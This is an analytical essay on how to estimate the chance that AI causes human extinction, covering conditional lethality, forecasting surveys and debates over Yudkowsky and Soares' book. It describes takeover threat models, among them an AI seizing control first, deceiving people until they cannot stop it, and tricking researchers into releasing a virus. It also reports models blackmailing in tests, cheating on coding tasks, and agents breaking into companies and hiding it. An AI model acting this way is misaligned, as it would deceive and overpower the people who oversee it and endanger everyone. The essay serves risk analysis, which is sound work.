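*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) attributes much of this disagreement to where the scientists work. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons have argued that it is unlikely. Most of these scientists accept that large amounts of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there. A United Nations panel expects to publish a study of the question in 2027.

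The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested, did not settle the dispute. Its committee reviewed existing research without doing its own modelling, and radioactive fallout was outside its scope. It found that uncertainty accumulates at each step from explosion to fire, smoke, climate, crops and society. The committee criticised earlier studies for assuming that countries would use their whole arsenals, and its own largest scenario involves 2,000 warheads. RAND's scenario, in which an AI launches everything, is much more severe. RAND's conclusion therefore does not depend on anyone showing restraint, but it concerns a larger war than those the committee wants scientists to model.

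Even some of the gravest warnings about nuclear winter do not predict extinction. Alan Robock, a scientist who studies it, told the NZ Herald that it "could kill most of humanity", with perhaps ten times as many deaths from starvation as from the explosions. The same article notes that New Zealand would do better than most countries in a war confined to the Northern Hemisphere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* describes a decade too cold for growing food, which would kill most people and animals, but calls extinction "debatable". Ladish explains in *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* that wind spreads fallout very unevenly and that many southern countries would probably receive little. Some places would almost certainly escape it, even if an attacker used the existing weapons to try to irradiate everyone.

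Vermeer's comparison with the dinosaurs is weaker evidence. Humans and dinosaurs have little in common, so people might die out from less soot than the dinosaurs did, or might survive more of it. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that some scholars think human populations would survive an impact of the same size, while others think it would threaten extinction.

There is less research on whether an engineered disease could kill everyone, and the history of natural diseases is only a partial guide. Infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. By one estimate, diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas killed 90% of the Indigenous population. If disease killed the same share of people worldwide, 820 million would survive. But an engineered disease might combine properties that do not occur together in natural ones. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one judgement that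 the chance of extinction from an engineered biological agent is extremely low, and another, by the philosopher Toby Ord, that it may be as high as one in 30 over the coming century. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers extinction "a very high bar", even for several threats in combination. Losing control of a system that plans better than people do is the AI scenario in the review most directly linked to extinction.

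### If the AI takes control first

A month after RAND published its study, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit group, objected that the study had examined only three ways of killing people. The group argued that a future AI could use other methods, and that people cannot reliably predict the plans of something much more intelligent than they are. The objection is correct that the study is limited, since other methods could work even if these three would probably fail. But this does not make any particular method more likely to succeed, or change RAND's findings about the physical effects of nuclear weapons.

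The group's other objection is more damaging. RAND considered an AI that tries to kill everyone while people can still resist. According to the Observatory, an AI could seize control first, which requires far fewer deaths, and cause extinction later by any means and over any period. The group gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of its nine million people, or about 0.01%.

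If an AI gained this kind of control, several of the obstacles RAND identified would become much smaller. The AI would no longer have to hide a chemical plant from inspectors, and it could disarm people and stop them from building shelters. Isolated communities may escape a war or an epidemic because these eventually end, but isolation would give them much less protection against an AI that could keep searching for centuries.

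The AI would first have to take control and then keep it, so the objection does not show that extinction would be easy overall. A country that surrenders to an occupier may also later regain control. Germany ruled the Netherlands through soldiers and officials, many of them Dutch, until other armies defeated Germany in 1945. An AI that depended on people in the same way could not kill all of them without losing its support. It would still need two of RAND's four capabilities, control of physical systems and the ability to run without human maintainers. It would need to deceive people only until they could no longer stop it. Whether it would then want to kill them is a separate question.

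RAND's study is therefore good evidence against the idea that an AI could easily wipe out humanity by launching the world's nuclear weapons. It is much weaker evidence about what an AI could do after it had taken over, because that AI would face almost none of the resistance that makes RAND's scenarios difficult.

### What "certain" can mean

A scenario is certain to be fatal if its description includes everyone's death. If S is "a superintelligence seizes power and succeeds in killing everyone", P(E|S) is one by definition, and we learn nothing about superintelligence from it. A more useful description leaves out the outcome, such as "an AI releases an engineered pathogen", so that an analyst can investigate whether anyone would survive.

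When the description leaves the outcome open, a claim of certainty may be about the world or the analyst's state of mind. *Physical certainty* means that no survivable place remains, whatever people do. For example, the Sun will eventually become bright enough to make the Earth uninhabitable to animals, and anyone still living here without protection will then die. *An analyst's confidence* is how strongly they believe that nobody would survive. High confidence can come from a careful calculation or merely from being unable to think of a way to survive.

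None of RAND's three scenarios would be physically certain to kill everyone. The climate scenario comes closest, because it would remove every natural refuge. But Mars has no natural refuge either, and Salotti calculated that 110 people might sustain themselves there with the right equipment. People might also survive in a sealed settlement on an overheated Earth, so an uninhabitable climate would not by itself make extinction certain. Such a settlement would face different problems from one on Mars, and nobody has built one that could last for generations. Survivors would also need enough time to prepare and freedom from attack.

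An AI in permanent control of the planet could deny them both. If it was determined to kill everyone, P(E|S) might be very close to one even if much of the Earth remained habitable, because the AI could find people and respond to whatever they did to escape. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make a similar point about deliberate attackers, who can anticipate plans for survival. Extinction would still not be physically certain, since the AI might break down, overlook a group or change its objective, but the chance of any of these would be small.

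An analyst's confidence should usually be lower than the calculation suggests, because the calculation itself may be wrong. Suppose an analyst calculates that a scenario would leave no survivors, but believes there is a 5% chance of a serious error in the model. If the model is wrong, the analyst thinks survival and extinction are equally likely. Then

P(E|S) = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975

so the scenario has a conditional lethality of 97.5%, even though the model predicts that everyone dies. Making the imagined disaster more severe would not necessarily reduce the remaining doubt. The analyst would need better reasons to trust the model.

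ÓhÉigeartaigh identifies three obstacles to estimating the probability of human extinction: some possible causes are extremely rare, others have never occurred, and several may interact in ways that are difficult to model. Nobody can check a prediction of human extinction against earlier cases, because there are none. An estimate of 99% may be sincere and well argued, but it lacks the support that an engineer's estimate has when thousands of similar machines have already failed.

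Any estimate also needs a time limit, as Sienicki and Sienicki emphasise. If a war left only 5,000 farmers on a remote island, its conditional lethality would be close to zero over one year but might be much higher over ten thousand years, because a single drought or epidemic could kill everyone who was left.

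## Why realistic threats and certainly fatal threats are seldom the same

The two criteria are logically independent, so a threat can meet both, either one alone, or neither.

| | Leaves no survivors | Leaves survivors |
|---|---|---|
| **Realistic** | A superintelligence that does not need people takes permanent control of the planet (disputed) | Criminals use AI agents to disable a water company for several months |
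| **Far-fetched** | An AI steers an asteroid into the Earth that is large enough to boil the oceans | A chatbot no better than today's talks an entire national army into mutiny within a week |

The top left cell is the disputed one. Some people doubt that such a machine will exist or could seize control. Others accept that it might, but doubt that it would then kill everyone. Either doubt is enough to move the scenario into another cell.

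The two properties are logically independent, but threats that are both realistic and certainly fatal are rarer than chance would suggest, because the things that make a threat fatal to everyone usually make it harder to carry out. Cheap houses in the middle of a capital city are rare for a similar reason.

### The cost of closing every escape route

Suppose someone uses AI to design a contagious virus and releases it. Many people might die, but for extinction the virus would also have to reach every region and every isolated group, and something would have to kill the people who were immune. The probability that all of this happens cannot exceed the probability of the least likely part.

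The invented figures below show the effect if the first release has a 10% chance of happening, the added conditions have chances of 20%, 5% and 10% (each given the ones before it), and extinction is impossible unless all of them hold.

| Scenario | P(S) | P(E\|S) | Probability of extinction by this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone releases the virus | 10% | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| ... and it spreads to every region | 2% | 0.45% | 0.009% |
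| ... and no isolated group escapes | 0.1% | 9% | 0.009% |
| ... and something hunts down the immune | 0.01% | 90% | 0.009% |

From the first row to the last, the scenario becomes a thousand times less likely and a thousand times more lethal. The overall probability of extinction stays the same, because all four rows describe the same world in different amounts of detail. Adding these conditions to a story makes it more frightening without making extinction more likely. Two people can therefore disagree about whether "the virus threat" is realistic or fatal because one is thinking of the first row and the other of the last.

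Not every added detail makes a scenario more lethal. Naming the attacker's home city, for example, only makes it less likely.

The same trade-off appears in ratings of how people might misuse AI. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent suffering on a vast scale, scores 13 scenarios out of 10 for plausibility and again for severity. The scenarios begin ten to twenty years ahead, in a world where AI has transformed the economy but people still decide how to use it.

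| Scenario | What happens | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned Metrics | Companies rush unreliable AI into medicine, welfare and government | 7 | 2 |
| Let Them Eat Cake | Automation leaves most people without work or political power | 6 | 4 |
| Catalytic Conflict | A false alarm from an AI monitoring system leads to nuclear war | 5 | 7 |
| 21st Century Visigoths | Cheap AI-designed weapons spread to terrorists | 5 | 8 |
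| Cascading Collapse | A computer virus brings down an automated world economy | 4 | 4 |
| The 60 Second War | The United States and China fight with weapons worse than nuclear ones | 4 | 9 |
| 2084 | China gains a huge lead in AI and conquers the world | 2 | 6 |
| Hell on Earth | AI propaganda spreads an ideology that glorifies suffering | 2 | 8 |

The two wars make the clearest comparison. In Catalytic Conflict, the countries fight with the kinds of nuclear weapons they already have. In The 60 Second War, they must first invent something worse, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, and then decide to build and use it even though it has no obvious military purpose. Martin calls that decision irrational and the most contentious part of the story. The extra assumptions raise the severity from 7 to 9 and lower the plausibility from 5 to 4.

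Across all 13 scenarios, plausibility and severity have a weak negative correlation of roughly −0.4, where −1 would mean that severity always fell in step as plausibility rose. Weapons that spread to terrorists, for example, score fairly high on both. The 2084 scenario scores low on plausibility partly because it is so specific. It requires China to turn totalitarian, pull far ahead of everyone else, and be confident of winning a nuclear war.

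Martin describes these scores as initial intuitions, meant to show which scenarios deserve more study, and a plausibility of 7 does not mean a 70% chance. Severity is the chance of an existential catastrophe, with 10 meaning certainty, which differs from conditional lethality. Hell on Earth scores 8 although its victims might live indefinitely. In 21st Century Visigoths, a terrorist virus kills more than half of humanity, yet Martin thinks a single attack by a small group would probably not cause extinction. The ratings also leave out takeovers by misaligned AI, so they have no bearing on the disputed cell.

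### When one cause meets several conditions

Each percentage in the virus example was the chance of a condition given that the earlier ones held. Someone who copies the method but estimates each condition separately before multiplying is assuming that the conditions are independent. If they share a cause, the answer can be far too low.

Take three conditions for extinction: an attack reaches the whole world, no refuge survives it, and something pursues the survivors. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that an AI gains a decisive lead over people in planning, technology and persuasion. Each condition has a 95% chance of being met if the AI has that lead, and a 1% chance if it doesn't. The overall probability of each condition is then 10.4%, and multiplying the three probabilities as if they were independent gives about 0.1%. But the true chance that all three hold is about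 8.6%, roughly 76 times higher, because they nearly always hold together or fail together.

Fatal threats are usually far-fetched, but the main exception is a threat whose steps all follow from one event. This exception explains much of the disagreement over AI. Sceptics see a long list of unlikely steps, while people who fear superintelligence see one event, the arrival of a machine that can outplan everybody, and regard the remaining steps as its consequences. Bengio and colleagues give some reasons to expect several abilities to arrive together. An AI system might learn persuasion, deception and programming from the same human examples, and it could run many copies of itself in parallel that exchange information very quickly.

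Human safeguards that look separate may also fail together, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, because they depend on the same communications, institutions or sources of information. A country whose five emergency services all use one telephone network is less protected than one whose services use separate networks. The shared cause need not be a hostile machine. In the story by Critch and Tsimerman that ends with solar panels covering the farmland, robots first become both the main workers and a majority of voters. That single change deprives people of their income and of the political power to protect their food supply, and when they resort to violence, the machines easily defeat them.

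In this exception, the shared cause leaves fewer assumptions to dispute, but it does not establish the ones that remain. A decisive lead might let an AI find every refuge, but it would not by itself give the AI a reason to look, so the goal needs a separate explanation. The lead also needs to be explained. In the calculation above, nearly all of the 8.6% comes from the assumed 10% chance of a decisive lead, and a reader who thinks that chance is one in a million would find extinction about as unlikely.

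### The formulas

The probability that a scenario happens and kills everyone is

P(S and E) = P(S) × P(E|S)

This follows from what "given" means. If there are 1,000 equally likely futures and the scenario happens in 100 of them, P(S) is 10%. If everyone dies in 20 of those 100, P(E|S) is 20%. The scenario happens and everyone dies in 20 of the 1,000 futures, or 2%, which is 10% of 20%. The formula holds whether or not the scenario's steps have a common cause, as long as the analyst has estimated P(S) for the whole scenario.

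It covers only one route to extinction. To get the total probability, an analyst must add the chance that everyone dies without the scenario happening:

P(E) = P(S) × P(E|S) + P(E and not S)

Sienicki and Sienicki extend this to every kind of permanent loss. They count three outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Let X mean that at least one of these happens, let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe brought about by AI, and let Q be the chance of avoiding all three outcomes if C occurs. Then

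P(X) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(X and not C)

The first term covers catastrophes that lead to a permanent loss. The second covers permanent losses without such a catastrophe, for example through gradual and peaceful disempowerment. Suppose C has a probability of 10%, Q is 80%, and the second term is 3%. The total is 2% plus 3%, or 5%. More than half of the danger then comes from futures in which the catastrophe never occurs, and an analyst who studied only disasters would miss it.

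To avoid a permanent loss, humanity must survive, keep or regain the capacity for a civilisation, and keep or regain its influence over the future. If each of these has a 90% chance after a catastrophe, Q is also 90%. This is because extinction would end civilisation and human influence too, so its 10% chance accounts for the whole 10% chance of each of the other two losses. Multiplying the three chances to get about 73% is an easy mistake, which treats the three failures as independent.

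Q can fall even as the world becomes safer. Suppose new safeguards prevent many of the milder catastrophes, so that P(C) drops from 10% to 5%, while the chance of a catastrophe that leads to permanent loss drops from 2% to 1.5%. Q then falls from 80% to 70%, because the remaining catastrophes are worse on average. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend comparing the combined risk rather than Q alone. They don't estimate any of these quantities for AI, and they stress that the formula is only a way to keep track of them. Showing that a catastrophe would lead to a permanent loss requires a separate argument about causes.

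### Two threats that change places

The two threats in this example and their figures are invented. Threat A is fairly likely and would kill one person in twenty on average. Threat D is a hundred times less likely but would usually kill everyone. The world has 8.2 billion people.

| | Threat A | Threat D |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 0.1% |
| Average share of humanity killed if it happens | 5% | 95% |
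| Average deaths if it happens | 410 million | 7.79 billion |
| Conditional lethality | 0.01% | 90% |
| Expected deaths | 41 million | 7.8 million |
| Probability of extinction | 0.001% | 0.09% |

*Expected deaths* are the probability of a threat multiplied by the average number of people it would kill. On that measure, A is about five times worse than D. The probability of extinction is the first row multiplied by the conditional lethality, and on that measure D is 90 times worse than A. Both rankings are correct. They differ because expected deaths count each death equally, while the probability of extinction excludes any disaster that leaves survivors, however many people it kills.

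The rankings are not equally secure. If the true probability of D were 0.6% instead of 0.1%, D would be worse on both measures, and few people could tell those probabilities apart for an event that has never happened. D's higher ranking on extinction seems more secure, but it depends on A's conditional lethality being as low as 0.01%. If that figure were 1%, A would be slightly more likely than D to cause extinction. Analysts seldom have good evidence about such small chances of extinction.

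### What forecasters have estimated

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various global disasters. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports separate figures for catastrophe and extinction. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction again meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, with the extinction figure also shown as a share of the catastrophe figure.

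| Cause and forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, according to AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI, according to superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons, according to superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |

Both groups thought that an AI catastrophe would probably leave survivors. The last column only approximates conditional lethality, because the ratio of two medians may not match any individual forecaster's ratio, and a slow extinction might never kill 10% of humanity within five years. Still, the differences are large. As with the invented threats, the superforecasters' ranking reverses between catastrophe and extinction. They considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons.

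The superforecasters' ratio was also higher for later dates. Their extinction figure for AI was about 1% of their catastrophe figure for 2030, 4% for 2050 and 18% for 2100. One natural explanation is that they expected later systems to be more capable and to cause disasters that would be harder to survive.

Participants gave written arguments about both quantities in the formula. Some argued that people would refuse to give AI control of critical systems, which is a reason to lower P(S). Others pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places and that killing them would take an AI a lot of effort for little gain, which is a reason to lower P(E|S). Participants on the other side suggested that an AI might not have to hunt anyone down, because it could make the Earth uninhabitable while adapting the planet to its own needs, for instance by lowering the temperature.

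Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities. Among the top fifth of the AI experts, the medians were 3% for catastrophe and 0.24% for extinction, but that group contained only five people. The scoring method is also new, and skill at guessing other people's opinions may be only weakly related to skill at predicting events decades away.

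These forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. The participants expected such progress to matter. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked them to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or would transform the world as profoundly. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

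Later surveys are hard to compare with the tournament because they ask about different outcomes. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. An existential catastrophe can leave billions of people alive, so neither number is a forecast of extinction. The institute's newer *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has one question about AI directly killing more than 10% of humanity and another about smaller harms.

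Others set a far lower threshold for catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave each of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 5% chance of catastrophic harm, even if governments and companies took sensible precautions. This is less alarming than it sounds beside the tournament's results, because the threshold, according to *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken*, was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A million deaths is about 0.01% of humanity, while the tournament's catastrophe would require 820 million. An event could also pass the financial threshold without killing anyone.

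*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* warns that some studies estimate the probability of extinction, others estimate the probability of a global catastrophe or the collapse of civilisation, and some never specify how severe the event would be. Comparing their percentages therefore means comparing the probabilities of different events.

### Two common errors

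People who overlook the gap between catastrophe and extinction tend to make one of two mistakes.

A threat can be serious even if it would not kill everyone. Threat A has almost no chance of causing extinction, but if it happened it would kill roughly five times as many people as the Second World War. In Cascading Collapse, Martin considers extinction very unlikely and millions of deaths plausible. A survivable disaster can also make the next one worse. Martin gives Misaligned Metrics a severity of 2 because it does little direct damage, but warns that a society full of unreliable AI and misinformation would be less able to deal with a war or a dangerous new system.

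The second mistake is to assume that a serious threat would kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating either serious harm or an impressive test result as evidence for the whole path to extinction. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the break-in was evidence that AI can plan and carry out a large attack on computer systems, but not that an AI could keep itself supplied with electricity after society had collapsed or reach people on a remote island.

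The second mistake can lead to the first. Someone who hears that AI-assisted cyberattacks will end humanity, and then learns that most people would survive them, may conclude that the whole danger was invented and stop paying for the engineers who keep the water supply secure.

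## Whether a fatal threat needs a known mechanism

RAND could study nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change because scientists know roughly how each kills. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone by a method nobody can name in advance. If they are right, P(E|S) could be close to one even when the description of S mentions no weapon. Their critics reply that the claim can't be checked without a mechanism.

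### The argument from a stronger opponent

The argument has four steps:

1. A player who is much stronger than the opponent almost always wins.
2. An observer can predict this result without predicting the moves.
3. A superintelligence with goals that conflict with ours would be a much stronger player than humanity.
4. If it won, everyone would die.

The first step is easiest to see in chess, where players have numerical ratings. If the stronger player's rating is higher by D points, the weaker player's expected score per game is

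1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the chess program Stockfish a rating of 3700 and the human record as 2882. The difference is 818 points, so the best human player in history could expect about one point in every 112 games. Yet Stockfish does not understand chess better than people in every respect. It misjudges some unusual positions that a human can see are drawn, and it would still win the match. An AI might likewise defeat people without being better than them at everything.

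For the second step, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between hard and easy predictions in their introduction, "Hard Calls and Easy Calls". The weather a month from now is a hard call. The fate of a lottery ticket is an easy call. Nobody knows which numbers will come up, but the ticket will almost certainly lose, because nearly every possible draw makes it lose. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* singles out the lottery passage for praise. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents the whole book as a defence of one easy call, that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it.

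Yudkowsky had used the same idea years earlier. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, he predicts that aliens will have no sense of humour. This only denies that aliens share one peculiarity of human minds, although it sounds like a specific claim about them. He calls such a claim an *antiprediction*. "A superintelligence will not want what we want" could be another.

The odds in a lottery can be calculated because anyone can count the possible draws, but "almost all pathways" is a judgement when applied to AI. Nobody knows how to count possible minds or futures, and developers don't pick a mind at random. They train it, and how closely the result follows the training is one of the main things in dispute.

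The chapter "We'd Lose" covers the third step. Holden Karnofsky had defended a similar claim in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, before discussing whether AI systems would want to attack. He thought the ability to defeat humanity was itself a reason to worry, since people do not normally keep things around that could end civilisation if they tried.

Karnofsky's "defeat" also includes being enslaved or forcibly contained, so a complete victory for the AI would not settle the fourth step. The chess analogy doesn't help here, because losing a chess game doesn't kill the player. Soares addressed this step on the Clearer Thinking podcast, claiming that if AI systems use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about people, "we tend to die as a side effect". Whether a victorious AI would spare people depends on its goals, and we can infer little about those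 from its strength.

### The story of Sable

The second part of the book tells how an AI called Sable, built by an invented company called Galvanic, escapes and brings about human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against treating this story as the missing mechanism. In *Resources for Part II*, they write that the scenario "isn't a prediction", because each choice in the plot may be plausible, but a few such choices together make the particular path very unlikely. The blogger Scott Alexander also noted their caveats in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*.

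They chose the setting partly for convenience. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they explain that they set the story close to the present because a later date would have forced them to invent more technology. They also slowed it down. According to *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have jumped straight to superintelligence. They considered that entirely plausible but thought readers would find it less so. The real future, they expect, will be full of odd details that would look absurd in fiction, which is why they call their version "more plausible, and thus less realistic". (Here "plausible" means believable to a reader.)

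The story is an illustration, so the case depends on the book's first part. Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten or a hundred stories might have been more convincing, and they sketch three other openings. In one, researchers find a way for AI to learn continually. In another, progress stalls for years until someone discovers a better algorithm. In the third, AI slowly spreads through the economy without any breakthrough, and people patch each problem as it appears, until the AI systems are strong enough to push humanity aside if they tried.

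These openings differ a great deal in how AI becomes powerful, but in each of them it ends up with goals of its own and people can't stop it. A hundred such stories would show that many histories could lead to that point, but a reader who doubted the goals or the power would doubt all hundred. Yudkowsky and Soares invite such readers to write a detailed story in which things go well, and say that the attempts they have seen tend to make the AI too easy to align or too weak. That judgment relies on the arguments in the first part of the book, so the exercise cannot independently support those arguments.

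### From the chessboard to the world

In chess, both players start with equal forces, see the whole board and obey the same fixed rules, so skill decides nearly everything. By contrast, a conflict between people and an AI would begin with people controlling the power stations, factories and armies.

In chess, skill can make up for some disadvantage in material. The engine Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in 2020 after starting two pawns down. But a competent amateur with a full set of pieces would beat any engine that had only a king and three pawns. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* complains that people imagine a superintelligence as the hero of a television series, who can always think of a way out, even from a box buried underground. Nobody knows how large a disadvantage an AI would start with, or how large a disadvantage it could overcome.

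The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general version of this objection in *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate *capability*, what a system can do, from *power*, what it is in a position to change in the world, and they attribute human power to tools more than to raw intelligence. On this view, an AI's power depends largely on what people connect it to. They list ways to limit that power without perfect alignment, such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the permissions it needs for its task. They also consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", as quoted in the reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*. They would therefore reject the third step without comparing strengths.

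The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar conclusion from history. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) writes that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Games such as Go and Diplomacy reward little besides strategic reasoning, but rulers are powerful because a great many people accept their authority. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, acquired an empire.

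One reader replied to Patel that people struggle to combine the talents of different individuals, whereas thousands of copies of one AI could unite a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people and pursue a single goal. Trevithick's example seems to support this reply as much as the objection, because it suggests that intelligence brings power once there is enough of it working together. Patel also expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means. Humans could still lose in that case, even with no AI mastermind scheming against them.

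Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, objects that a virus is hard to make even with a good design. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, he compared the task to building with Lego without instructions. The parts have to go together in the right order and at the right temperature, and one misplaced piece ruins the whole. If a good design were enough, he argued, developing drugs would be easy. He added that instructions for chemical weapons are freely available online, yet such weapons are rare because governments control the supplies.

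In the same report, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI scenarios, described how an AI might get the laboratory work done. Researchers already ask AI models which experiments to run, so a much cleverer model could trick a researcher into making and releasing a virus. Soares suggested that an AI could use an automated laboratory instead. Either arrangement would let the AI run experiments but would not prevent failed attempts. A more intelligent experimenter would need fewer tries, but each would still take time because intelligence does not make cells grow faster. Xing has shown that making a virus would be slow and uncertain, but it would take a further argument to show that a superintelligence could never do it, especially if nobody realised what the work was for.

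### Whether anyone can test the claim

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN that scientific claims must be falsifiable, or they start to resemble religious ones. A claim is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would prove it wrong. You can test the claim that Stockfish will beat you at chess by playing a game against it. Testing the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone would require building one, and if the claim were true, nobody would be left to record the result.

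The fullest version of this objection comes from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They work at Mechanize, an AI company, and mention that critics accuse their work of endangering the world. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that also makes predictions about earlier and weaker systems, not for an actual murderous superintelligence, and they say the book offers no such theory. When AI models are friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers trained them to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning could cast a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office as a possible murderer.

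The book's online supplement does list some evidence, including models that resorted to blackmail in tests, cheated on programming tasks or drove users into delusion. Yudkowsky and Soares take these cases as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are thoroughly human, and also rare in AI models. The rarity is relevant, but the resemblance to people is not very reassuring, since a human with overwhelming power can also be extremely dangerous.

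The two sides do disagree about something observable, which is whether people will have a long period in which to correct AI systems' mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work on the first attempt after it. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to take over the world, and they expect AI systems to spend time in the same position, making mistakes that people can correct.

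The summer of 2026 looked much like that middle period. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies and hid what they were doing, but people found out and had not lost control of the world. This fits the expectation that problems would appear while people could still respond, but it fits less well with Barnett and colleagues' confidence that developers were already making models much more controllable by patching successive versions.

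Gradual progress doesn't remove the threshold either. Even if AI systems slowly become able to defeat humanity, there is a first day on which an attempt would succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI systems to captive dragons, which will roast their captors once they are grown, whether they grow quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist and so cannot be evidence. But the comparison does raise the question of whether dangerous systems would misbehave early, in which case patching works, or behave well until they are strong enough to win, in which case it fails. Researchers can look for signs of the second pattern in models that are still weak, although a model that was good at it would be hard to catch.

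An untestable claim can still be true, and its denial is usually just as hard to test. Nobody can run an experiment today to show that a superintelligence would leave people alive. The lack of a test is therefore no reason to put P(E|S) near zero or near one.

### The dilemma of detail

Coxon, who had admitted how hard specific scenarios are to convey, also wrote that he needed to "work on" explaining exactly how AI would end humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*. Some of the difficulty would remain even if he explained it well. Critics can check a specific story, but it is unlikely to happen exactly as told, and an expert in almost any field it touches can find a fault in it. A general claim avoids both problems by leaving critics nothing to check.

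The CNN report shows people moving between realistic threats and certainly fatal ones. The reporter considered viruses, robots and nuclear weapons and found obstacles to each. Soares then said the worry was an AI that could start from almost nothing and make its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced, rather than one that takes ours. Xing called this kind of argument "handwaving" and said it was acceptable in conversation but not as a basis for legislation, which needs a chain of physical evidence.

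How much a critic achieves by refuting one story depends on what the other stories have in common. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI has ten possible routes to victory, each with an independent 30% chance of working. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. In the second row of the table, all ten routes also depend on a shared step that has a 50% chance of being possible.

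| | All ten routes open | One route refuted | Shared step cut to a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared step | 97.2% | 96.0% | – |
| One shared step | 48.6% | 48.0% | 1.0% |

Proving that one route is impossible lowers the total by about one percentage point or less, but showing that the shared step is very unlikely removes nearly all of the danger, including from routes nobody has thought of, if they also need that step.

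Objections to AI extinction stories vary widely in how many routes they block. Khlaaf told CNN that nuclear facilities are air-gapped, or physically separated from the internet. That obstructs one route, and only partly, since the Stuxnet worm reached Iran's nuclear facilities on a USB drive. Xing's point about laboratory work counts against both Larsen's virus and Soares's, but not against robots. Walsh treated a method that humans cannot imagine as one more route, ranking it the least probable of five causes of extinction. For Yudkowsky and Soares, such a method stands for all the routes that nobody has listed, so refuting the other four causes would hardly affect it.

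*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, raised the stronger objection that an AI would depend on human workers, an obstacle RAND also identified. The paper argued that this dependence would last until mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories and data centres all ran without people, and that a superintelligence would presumably keep us alive until then. It also argued that robotics advances more slowly than software, and that every stage of automation would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

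Almost any route on which the AI outlives humanity includes this step. An AI that did not care about its own survival could skip it, but would then have to kill everyone before its electricity failed. Soares also takes the step seriously. He told CNN that robots able to build factories and more robots would amount to a new mechanical form of life, and that people might "silently cross the point of no return". The two sides therefore agree on where the danger would lie but disagree about whether anyone would notice in time. The need for this step also rules out fewer scenarios than it first seems to, because an AI could take control while people still did the work and replace them later.

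### When the model leaves out the danger

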